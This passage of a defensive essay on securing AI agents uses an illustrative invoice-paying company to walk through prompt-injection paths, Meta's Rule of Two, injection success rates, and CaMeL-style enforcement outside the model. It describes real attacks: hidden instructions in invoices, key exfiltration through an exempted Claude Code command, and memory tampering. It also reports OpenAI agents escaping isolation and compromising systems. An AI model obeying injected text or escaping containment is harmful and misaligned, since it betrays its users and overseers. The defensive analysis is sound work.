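- web pages
- notes in the accounting records
- the agent's memory of earlier cases

It can also take three consequential actions: changing a supplier's bank details, releasing a payment, and sending free-form email. Any of the five channels could influence any of the three actions, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 paths. The channels and actions are illustrative, like the company's other figures.

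Removing a channel or an action closes every path that starts or ends there. The company first decides that the agent will accept only invoices. A small program takes the attachment from each email and discards the message. The company also removes the agent's web browser, limits its view of the accounting records to order numbers and amounts, and clears its memory before each invoice. Three paths remain, from the invoice to each of the three actions.

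The company then removes the agent's email tool and its permission to edit bank details, and sets the payment service to reject payments to any account not in the supplier register. The only path left is from an invoice to a payment to a registered account.

This result depends on who can edit the register. If the onboarding agent described earlier still adds suppliers, the company has to either count the application form as one of its channels or have a clerk verify each new supplier without relying on the form.

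### What the company gives up, and what an attacker can still do

The restricted agent is less useful. It cannot read an email explaining that half an order will arrive next week, look up a tax number online, or tell a supplier when to expect payment. It also forgets that a certain supplier always adds a freight charge, so it may query the same charge every month. Clerks have to handle these cases. If, for illustration, 20 of the 200 daily invoices each take a clerk ten minutes, that adds three hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day.

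The agent can take back some of this work without reopening a path. For example, a separate program could send suppliers one of three fixed messages, saying that the company has received, paid or held an invoice. The agent would choose only which message to send, so an attacker could not use the messages to reveal another supplier's prices.

An outsider without a registered account can no longer use the remaining path to send themselves money. A dishonest supplier still can, by inflating an amount, billing twice for the same order, or hiding text in an invoice to convince the agent that the goods have arrived. Someone who broke into a supplier's bank account could do the same. An ordinary program that checks each payment against the purchase order and delivery record would catch many of these attempts, and the payment caps limit the loss from the rest.

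An outsider might also cause trouble without profiting, for example by persuading the agent to pay the wrong supplier or pay too early. The reference attached to each payment is a less obvious danger. If the agent writes the reference freely, an attacker could plant an instruction in an invoice to include another supplier's prices, which the recipient would then read on a bank statement. The company can prevent this by having the payment service use the invoice number as the reference. A reviewer who considers only where the money goes, and not the information sent with it, will leave this leak off the path map.

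### Dangerous combinations of properties

A full map takes time to draw and becomes outdated whenever the company connects a new tool. Two rules of thumb are quicker to apply. The first is to check for what Simon Willison, a software developer, named the "lethal trifecta", an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real example. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes it as a demonstration that such an attack can extract data without the user doing anything.

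The trifecta concerns the theft of information, and a fraudster who wants the invoice agent to pay a false bill need not learn any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which supplied the forbidden combination in the earlier example of the coding assistant, covers harmful actions as well. In full, it allows an agent at most two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
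- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

The combination matters more than any single property because the attacks the rule targets require all three. In Meta's hypothetical example, an attacker sends spam instructing an email assistant to gather the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it runs in a test environment without private data, or if a person must approve each message to a new recipient. The developer can choose whichever restriction disrupts users least. An assistant that summarises incoming mail has to read messages from strangers and see the inbox, so requiring approval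 for outgoing messages is probably the least disruptive choice.

An agent can sometimes move from one permitted pair of properties to another. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because text from the internet is still in the model's context and could cause the agent to send out what it finds in those systems.

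The invoice agent still has all three properties after the company closes 14 of its 15 paths, because it reads invoices from outsiders, sees purchase orders and releases payments. If the company relied on human approval to satisfy the rule, a clerk would have to approve all 200 payments a day. Automatic checks by the payment service might qualify as another reliable means of validation, but the company would have to decide which attacks they reliably stop. For example, checking the account number stops payments to strangers but doesn't catch an inflated bill. The rule is a good first test, but the map gives more guidance here because it shows the reduction from 15 paths to one.

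An agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm, although Meta's original diagram of the rule marked every pair "Safe" (a copy appears in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). An agent that reads web pages and posts messages can spread spam for an attacker even if it has no access to anything private. The PocketOS agent deleted a database without receiving a hostile instruction from anyone. Meta says the rule does not protect against spam, agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

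The rule has another gap because it applies to one session at a time. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday, save a note about it, and consult the note on Tuesday in a session with access to private data and email. Each session appears to have only two properties, unless the company treats the saved note as untrustworthy input. Two agents that exchange messages can create the same problem within minutes.

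Some arrangements that satisfy the rule also rely on barriers that are weaker than they seem. A developer might run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and programs it can reach. The AI agent OpenClaw runs its tools in sandboxes, but its documentation, quoted by the security company Sophos, describes them as "not a perfect security boundary". Meta acknowledges that human approval can also fail, because a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

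### How often prompt injection succeeds

Meta intended the rule to apply only until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Models improved considerably during 2026, but published success rates are hard to compare because they depend on the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reported detailed results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quoted a figure for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered Claude Opus 5, and Cross covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. A dash in the table means the figure was quoted without that detail.

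| Model (2026) | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
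| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | – | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's measure of indirect injection | – | – | 2.87% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure is 100% minus the 97.13% robustness that OpenAI reported. OpenAI also reported 99.99% robustness to direct injections, but the lower score is the relevant one for the invoice agent because attackers reach it through the documents it reads.

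How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the task. With safeguards off and 200 attempts, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding environment but succeeded 78.6% of the time when it operated a graphical interface. A company therefore cannot assume that a model's best score applies to its own system. For example, an agent that reads invoices and calls a payment service does not closely resemble either test.

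More attempts also give an attacker a better chance of success, but treating the attempts as independent can misstate how much better. If each attempt against the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached about 79% after eight attempts. In the test, they needed 200, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. The earlier estimate for 100 forged invoices also assumes independence. The real chance could be lower if the forgeries resemble one another, or higher if the fraudster learns from each failure.

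Even with no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Real attackers, however, look for the cases the testers missed rather than choosing at random.

Outside tests and reviews are less reassuring. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to paying invoices than coding tests are. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking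 prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly in the card, beneath a reassuring headline. Progress in one setting evidently does not guarantee progress in another, since Fable 5 did better on the coding test than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which attackers had beaten 2.09% of the time.

At these rates, a company should decide which paths to leave open based on what a successful injection could do. A 2% success rate may be tolerable if the worst result is paying a registered supplier a few days early. It is much too high if a stranger could change a supplier's bank details, because anyone can easily send more invoices and one success can divert every later payment.

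## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Some prompt injections will probably always succeed, so the limits on an agent have to hold even when an outsider controls what its model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. An operating system checks each request to open a file and refuses any that the program has no permission to make, without predicting whether the program will misbehave.

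### The case for distrusting the model

The argument rests partly on history. Researchers tried for years to make image-recognition models withstand manipulated pictures, and attackers repeatedly found ways around the defences. Language models have followed the same pattern so far. According to the paper, a more robust model reduces the burden on the other defences but shouldn't be the only defence. Models are unpredictable, and an instruction in ordinary language often leaves unclear what the user meant to permit. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, since attackers can prepare text that gets past both.

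In the proposed arrangement, the model can only request actions, and a reference monitor approves or refuses them according to a written policy. At the invoice company, the payment service acts as the monitor, so it holds the bank credentials and the agent does not. The monitor can consist of several programs, such as one for payments and another for network traffic, as long as together they cover every route to a protected resource. Only the company can change the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand the agent's permissions.

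A written policy also has practical advantages over a model's training. A clerk can see which rule blocked a payment, and an engineer can analyse the rules without anticipating every attack. If the enforcement works, tightening a rule never permits an action that the old rule blocked, whereas retraining a model can make it more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

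The paper supports its position with eleven attacks on real AI products and tools, and lists the security principles that each one violated. Two of these principles, least privilege and complete mediation, come from the 1975 list. The paper adds three more:

- Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot alter the trusted parts of a system.
- Secure information flow means that sensitive data cannot reach an unauthorised party, even indirectly.
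- The "human weak link" principle calls for designs that allow for people misreading a warning or setting permissions too loosely.

All eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles the paper marks for each attack. Devin, Amp, Cursor and Claude Code are programming agents, and ChatGPT Operator browses the web.

| Attack | What the attacker gained | Other principles violated |
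|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot exfiltration | A user's private emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin exposed ports | The agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin secret leaks | Stored passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | Secrets from code and personal files | Least privilege |
| Claude Code exfiltration | Keys from a developer's computer | Least privilege |
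| AI ClickFix | Control of a computer through the agent operating it | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator injection | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory "SpAIware" | A copy of the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp command execution | Control of a developer's computer | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek account takeover | A user's account | Complete mediation |
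| Terminal DiLLMa | Control of a command-line window | Complete mediation |

In the Claude Code case, the product required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a routine network command that could also send data out. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read a secret key and send it to the attacker without anyone's approval. A list of permitted commands was too coarse, because the harm came from what the agent put into the command. A rule that the key may not leave the computer by any route would have covered the exempted command too.

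The table is better evidence that these principles are relevant than that they are sufficient. Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper, published ten of the eleven attacks, so the sample reflects one researcher's interests. The paper uses reasoning to identify what would have stopped each attack, without rebuilding the products to test it. For several attacks, it acknowledges that no guaranteed defence exists yet.

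### Following data through the system

Ordinary permissions determine whether an agent may open a file. Information-flow control also restricts what happens to the contents afterwards. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything computed from it, and checks the labels before the data leave the system or trigger an action. A label can record who may see the data, which protects secrets, or where the data came from, which protects against hostile input. At the invoice company, a price from one supplier's contract could carry a label that lets only the company and that supplier read it. The email program would then block any attempt to send the price to a competitor.

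Language models make this difficult. If a model reads a contract, an invoice and a web page before writing a sentence, the only safe assumption is that all three influenced the sentence. After enough steps, all data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The company can authorise exceptions, for example by treating an account number as trustworthy once a clerk has confirmed it by phone, but someone has to decide when an exception is safe. Another approach is to keep untrusted material away from the model that decides what to do.

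### How CaMeL would process an invoice

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces limits outside the model. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his earlier design kept attackers from changing the plan but still let them change the data. If a user wanted to send Bob a document, a hostile note could make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address as Bob's.

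CaMeL adds an interpreter that records where each value came from, and policies that use those records. Suppose that the invoice company's warehouse records a delivery, and its software sends the planning model this request: "Pay the invoice for order 3051 if its total matches the order." The planner sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. A simplified, illustrative version might be:

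```
order   = get_purchase_order(3051)
invoice = get_invoice_for(3051)
total   = ask_reader("What is the total due?", invoice, type=number)
if total == order.total:
    account = get_registered_account(order.supplier)
    pay(account, order.total)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. It tags the order as trusted because the order comes from the company's own database, and tags the invoice as coming from outside. It then passes the invoice to the second model, the reader, which has no tools and must return a number. The interpreter gives that number the same tag as the invoice and never passes the number to the planner.

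Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the requested action, its values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The company's policy could require the account to come from the supplier register and the amount to come from the purchase order. Both conditions are met, so the payment goes ahead.

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in the invoice to pay a different account. The reader may follow it, but it can only return a number, not call the payment tool. The tags matter if the planner carelessly writes a program that takes the account number from the invoice, where suppliers usually print it. The reader could then return the fraudster's account number, but that number would carry the invoice's tag, so the policy would refuse the payment.

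If the request did not include the order number, the program would have to get it from the invoice. Everything looked up with that number, including the registered account, would then count as influenced by an outsider, so a strict policy would refuse every payment. The company could make an exception for accounts in the register, but a fraudster could then influence which supplier gets paid.

For work this repetitive, the company could keep the reader, the interpreter and the policy but replace the planner with a plan that a programmer writes once and a colleague checks. The planner is more useful for an assistant whose tasks vary.

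### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which testers can plant injections. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared CaMeL with an unprotected agent on four models. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 21.2% of the time with Alibaba's Qwen3-max and 15.5% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four models, but it completed far fewer ordinary tasks with Qwen3-max and Llama. *SecureClaw* (2026) also found that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without attacks. A dash means the source gave no comparable figure.

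| Test | Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 50.5% (49 of 97) |
| *SecureClaw* | – | – | 29.9% (29 of 97) |

The spread suggests the setup matters a great deal. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it does badly if nobody has described the output's format. The *ToolFence* and *SecureClaw* teams were also presenting competing systems and had less reason to get the best results from CaMeL.

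CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task. In Li and colleagues' timing test, the average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without protection. At 81.7 seconds per invoice, the company could still process all 200 one after another in about four and a half hours. The delay would be much harder to accept in an assistant that answers customers.

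The perfect record against attacks applies only to AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that 12.3% of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max, probably because the planner relies on those descriptions. The rate was 35.2% on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps.

### Faster checks

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's delay to its repeated calls to models to generate and run code. Their own system, ToolFence, lets the agent work one step at a time as usual but checks each of the agent's requests against a detailed permission. A separate model writes these permissions from the user's request and receives no outside text. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission specifies the payment tool, the recipient, the amount and a limit of one use. An ordinary program blocks payments to anyone else and any second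 payment to BillPay. If the program cannot determine whether the first payment went through, it keeps the single use reserved until someone finds out. This would prevent the double payment that a late confirmation from the bank can cause.

ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. With Qwen3-max, it completed 64.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and let no attacks through. Much of the protection came from the checks on specific values. When the researchers removed them on another benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, although the program still checked which tool the agent used.

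The extra speed and flexibility come with a weaker guarantee. When the agent needs a step that its permissions do not cover, another model decides whether to allow it, so that model becomes part of the trusted computing base. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max. One reason, according to the researchers, is that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looks necessary, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

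### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks an action only when the program reaches it, so an agent may complete half a task before the policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the entire plan first. It converts the plan into a map of the states the program can pass through, and a standard tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the planner receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan.

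This method can enforce rules about order and completion, which are awkward to express as checks on a single action. The invoice company could require every plan to check the delivery record before paying, and to eventually send any held invoice to a clerk. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only while the program is running, such as who can currently open a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

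In a second test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result is weak evidence of how often a company would need the extra check. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it simplifies loops to keep the map finite.

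### When agents give each other instructions

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One retrieved job applicants' details from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary inside its instruction to the third agent, whose planner treated the entire instruction as trusted. A hostile sentence in the database could therefore reach that planner and make it add a step to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

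The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keep their tags when they pass to another agent. Across five models, each tested on 949 tasks under attack, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the test could not show any benefit for that model. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the defence might succeed more often.

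On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting the agents individually lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average losses were 13.4 points and another 0.85. Better models seem to write plans that cope with more situations, so the losses from this kind of protection may continue to shrink.

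The invoice company would face the same problem if its onboarding agent sent the invoice agent a message such as "New supplier registered", followed by text from the application form. The onboarding agent should pass the form's contents as data, however harmless they look.

### Objections and replies

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison welcomes CaMeL but is nervous about asking users to do this, and admits that after two decades of involvement in application security he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system. If a policy sends too many decisions to users, they may start approving everything. Software can draft a policy from a plain-language description, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that verifying whether the draft matches what people intended is an unsolved problem. The work of writing and maintaining policies is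 a much weaker objection for a narrow agent. The invoice company needs only a few rules for one payment tool, and without them the model would make the same decisions itself.

Another difficulty is that open-ended tasks need plans that change. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a programming agent looking for a bug cannot predict which files it will have to open. Even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. By a count the paper cites, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so the benchmark probably understates how much fixed plans hurt performance. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, committing to a plan too early caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks.

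Xiang and colleagues would let both plans and policies change during a task. Where a model has to approve a change, it would answer a narrow question and see only structured information, not raw outside text. An attacker would have less room to manipulate that model, but outside data could again influence the plan. For high-stakes work, the company can choose a safer but less convenient rule, under which the agent stops and a clerk takes over if an invoice doesn't fit the plan.

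Agents that operate a computer through its screen present a different problem, because the same click could log in, delete a file or approve a transfer, depending on where it lands. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner prepare for the screens the agent might encounter. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. On one set of 109 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 28.4% at the first attempt and 56.9% when success in any of five attempts counted. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to actions such as payments, because a company can't make a payment five times and keep only the best result.

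Christodorescu and colleagues describe how to apply policies to agents that use a browser. Software checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, and these requests have a clear meaning whichever button the agent clicked. The invoice company could more simply give its agent a payment tool with named fields and no access to the bank's website.

Finally, a value can come from a permitted source and still be false. Foerster and colleagues made a fake cookie notice that led the agent to follow a branch already in its plan, so the attacker did not need to add a step. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking other models to verify the result, but neither check reliably stopped their attacks. ToolFence failed more simply in one banking task, where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The program accepted the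 account because the request was an approved source.

At the invoice company, the equivalent would be a false account in the supplier register or a delivery record for goods that never arrived. The tags would be correct, but the money would still go to a thief. Limits outside the model can restrict how much the thief gets, but detecting the false record requires evidence from another source.

### Keeping the enforcing parts small

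With these designs, the company relies on the interpreter, the policies and the tags instead of the model, so a mistake in any of them can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that another team found such a mistake in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value tagged as trusted when untrusted data helped to determine it. For example, a plan might start with a supplier's main account and switch to a second one if the invoice contains a request to do so. If it contains no such request, the main account keeps its trusted tag, even though the invoice determined which account the plan used.

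Errors like this are a reason for economy of mechanism, the 1975 principle of keeping protection small and simple. A small program also gives the agent fewer ways to attack it, which matters more as models get better at finding security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in its internal evaluations escaped isolation through shared infrastructure and that they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete application of the security principles and rejects it as proof that containment cannot work. But it concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

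The invoice company's payment service should therefore do little more than compare the account with the register, the amount with the purchase order, and the running total with the ceilings. Other software can open attachments and interpret suppliers' messages. The service should run on a separate machine from the agent, and the agent should not be able to edit the service's settings, because the Amp attack worked by getting an agent to change its own configuration.

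## Using several models as a check, and why their errors coincide

The payment service's fixed rules cannot determine whether a freight charge is reasonable or whether two partial deliveries complete an order. If the company leaves such cases to models, it can ask several the same question and follow the majority. How much this helps depends mostly on how often the models are wrong about the same invoice.

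### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three models each decide whether to approve an invoice, each is wrong with probability p, and the company follows any two that agree. The vote goes wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to choose the two wrong models, so if the errors are independent:

probability of a wrong vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 1%, the vote's error rate is about 0.03%, 34 times lower than one model's. With the illustrative 200 invoices a day, a single model would make two mistakes a day, and the vote would make one about every 17 working days.

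Reliability engineers often replace the assumption of independence with the beta-factor model, in which a fixed fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects every component at once. If β is a tenth, each model has a 0.1% chance of a shared error and a 0.9% chance of an error of its own. A shared error always makes the majority wrong, which adds 0.1% to the vote's error rate. Putting 0.9% into the formula above adds another 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, or one mistake every four days, so the vote is now only eight times better than one model.

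Adding voters barely changes this. With five models and the same β, the vote still fails about 0.10% of the time, because no majority can correct an error that all five make. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but voting can never reduce the failure rate of a single model by more than a factor of 1/β, which is ten here. The beta-factor model is crude, since a real cause might affect two models but not the third, but it shows that a small share of common errors can cancel most of the benefit of voting.

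The formula overstates the risk when the models report an amount instead of a yes or no. Two wrong models may then give different amounts, and the company can stop the payment because no two models agree.

### Why programs written separately fail together

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority result. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

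Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

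Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Drawing students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those the researchers had examined involved students from both. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could still be useful, but that calculations that assumed independent failures would overstate its reliability.

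Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a theoretical reason to expect this, even from teams that never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent failures would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

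Voting can help much less when models find the same cases difficult. Suppose three models are each wrong on 1% of invoices, but all their errors fall on the most difficult tenth, where each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A majority vote then fails on 2.8% of the difficult invoices, or 0.28% of all invoices. This error rate is less than four times better than one model's, even though the models have nothing in common except which invoices they find difficult.

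*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two faulty programs from an experiment with nuclear reactor protection software. One could go wrong only by producing a 1 and the other only by producing a 0, so they were never wrong on the same input. An invoice agent that tends to approve too much and a checker that tends to refuse too much would complement each other similarly.

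### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 admission tests. The researchers ran the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs.

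Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. About 85 of those 115 expected coincidences involve a single bad program that failed 10,469 times and would often overlap with others by chance, so the comparison understates how closely the failures match. Among the 17 Rust programs, which do not include the bad one, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected under independence.

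Almost all the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

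The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its detailed analysis treats this one as a programming mistake. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority result.

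| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share that never failed | 56% (27 of 48) | 68% (11,844 of 17,296) |

The published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those programs failed on no others. Any group that contains two of the 18 therefore fails at least 419 times, because the vote does not correct their shared mistake.

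Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting the single bad program. Without that program, the mean for one program would be about 173 failures instead of 387, and the mean for groups of three would be about 123. Voting would then reduce failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of three. More testing could have achieved much of this with less effort, because the bad program had about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and would almost certainly have failed at least one of 1,000. The circle mistake is harder to find with random tests, since it affects only about one input in 2,400.

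The launch problem may also be unusually prone to shared failures. Bishop points out that many of its results depend on whether any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition then affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. In two experiments with flight software, the average group of three programs failed less often than one program, by a factor of about four in one experiment and about 13 in the other. The benefit evidently varies widely between tasks, so the company cannot take a figure for β from somebody else's experiment.

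### Which differences between models help

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied what makes failures less alike. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then combined the rest in groups of three and five. They counted a group as correct only if its majority passed every test for the problem. Single programs passed every test 88% of the time, while groups of three were correct 90% of the time and groups of five 91%.

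They also calculated how much more reliable each group would have been if its members had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. The table breaks down the result for groups of three.

| What the programs had in common or varied | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
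| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, using different languages helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least alike, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. However, some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing, and one pair became less reliable with five programs voting.

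No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was correct 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time. A company that has one clearly superior model may therefore reduce reliability by letting weaker models outvote it.

Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Even failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Most of the twelve models were small or had newer successors, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. However, the contest problems were precisely specified, and Nogueira and colleagues reasonably expect at least as much overlap on ambiguous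 real-world tasks.

### Shared errors in other kinds of work

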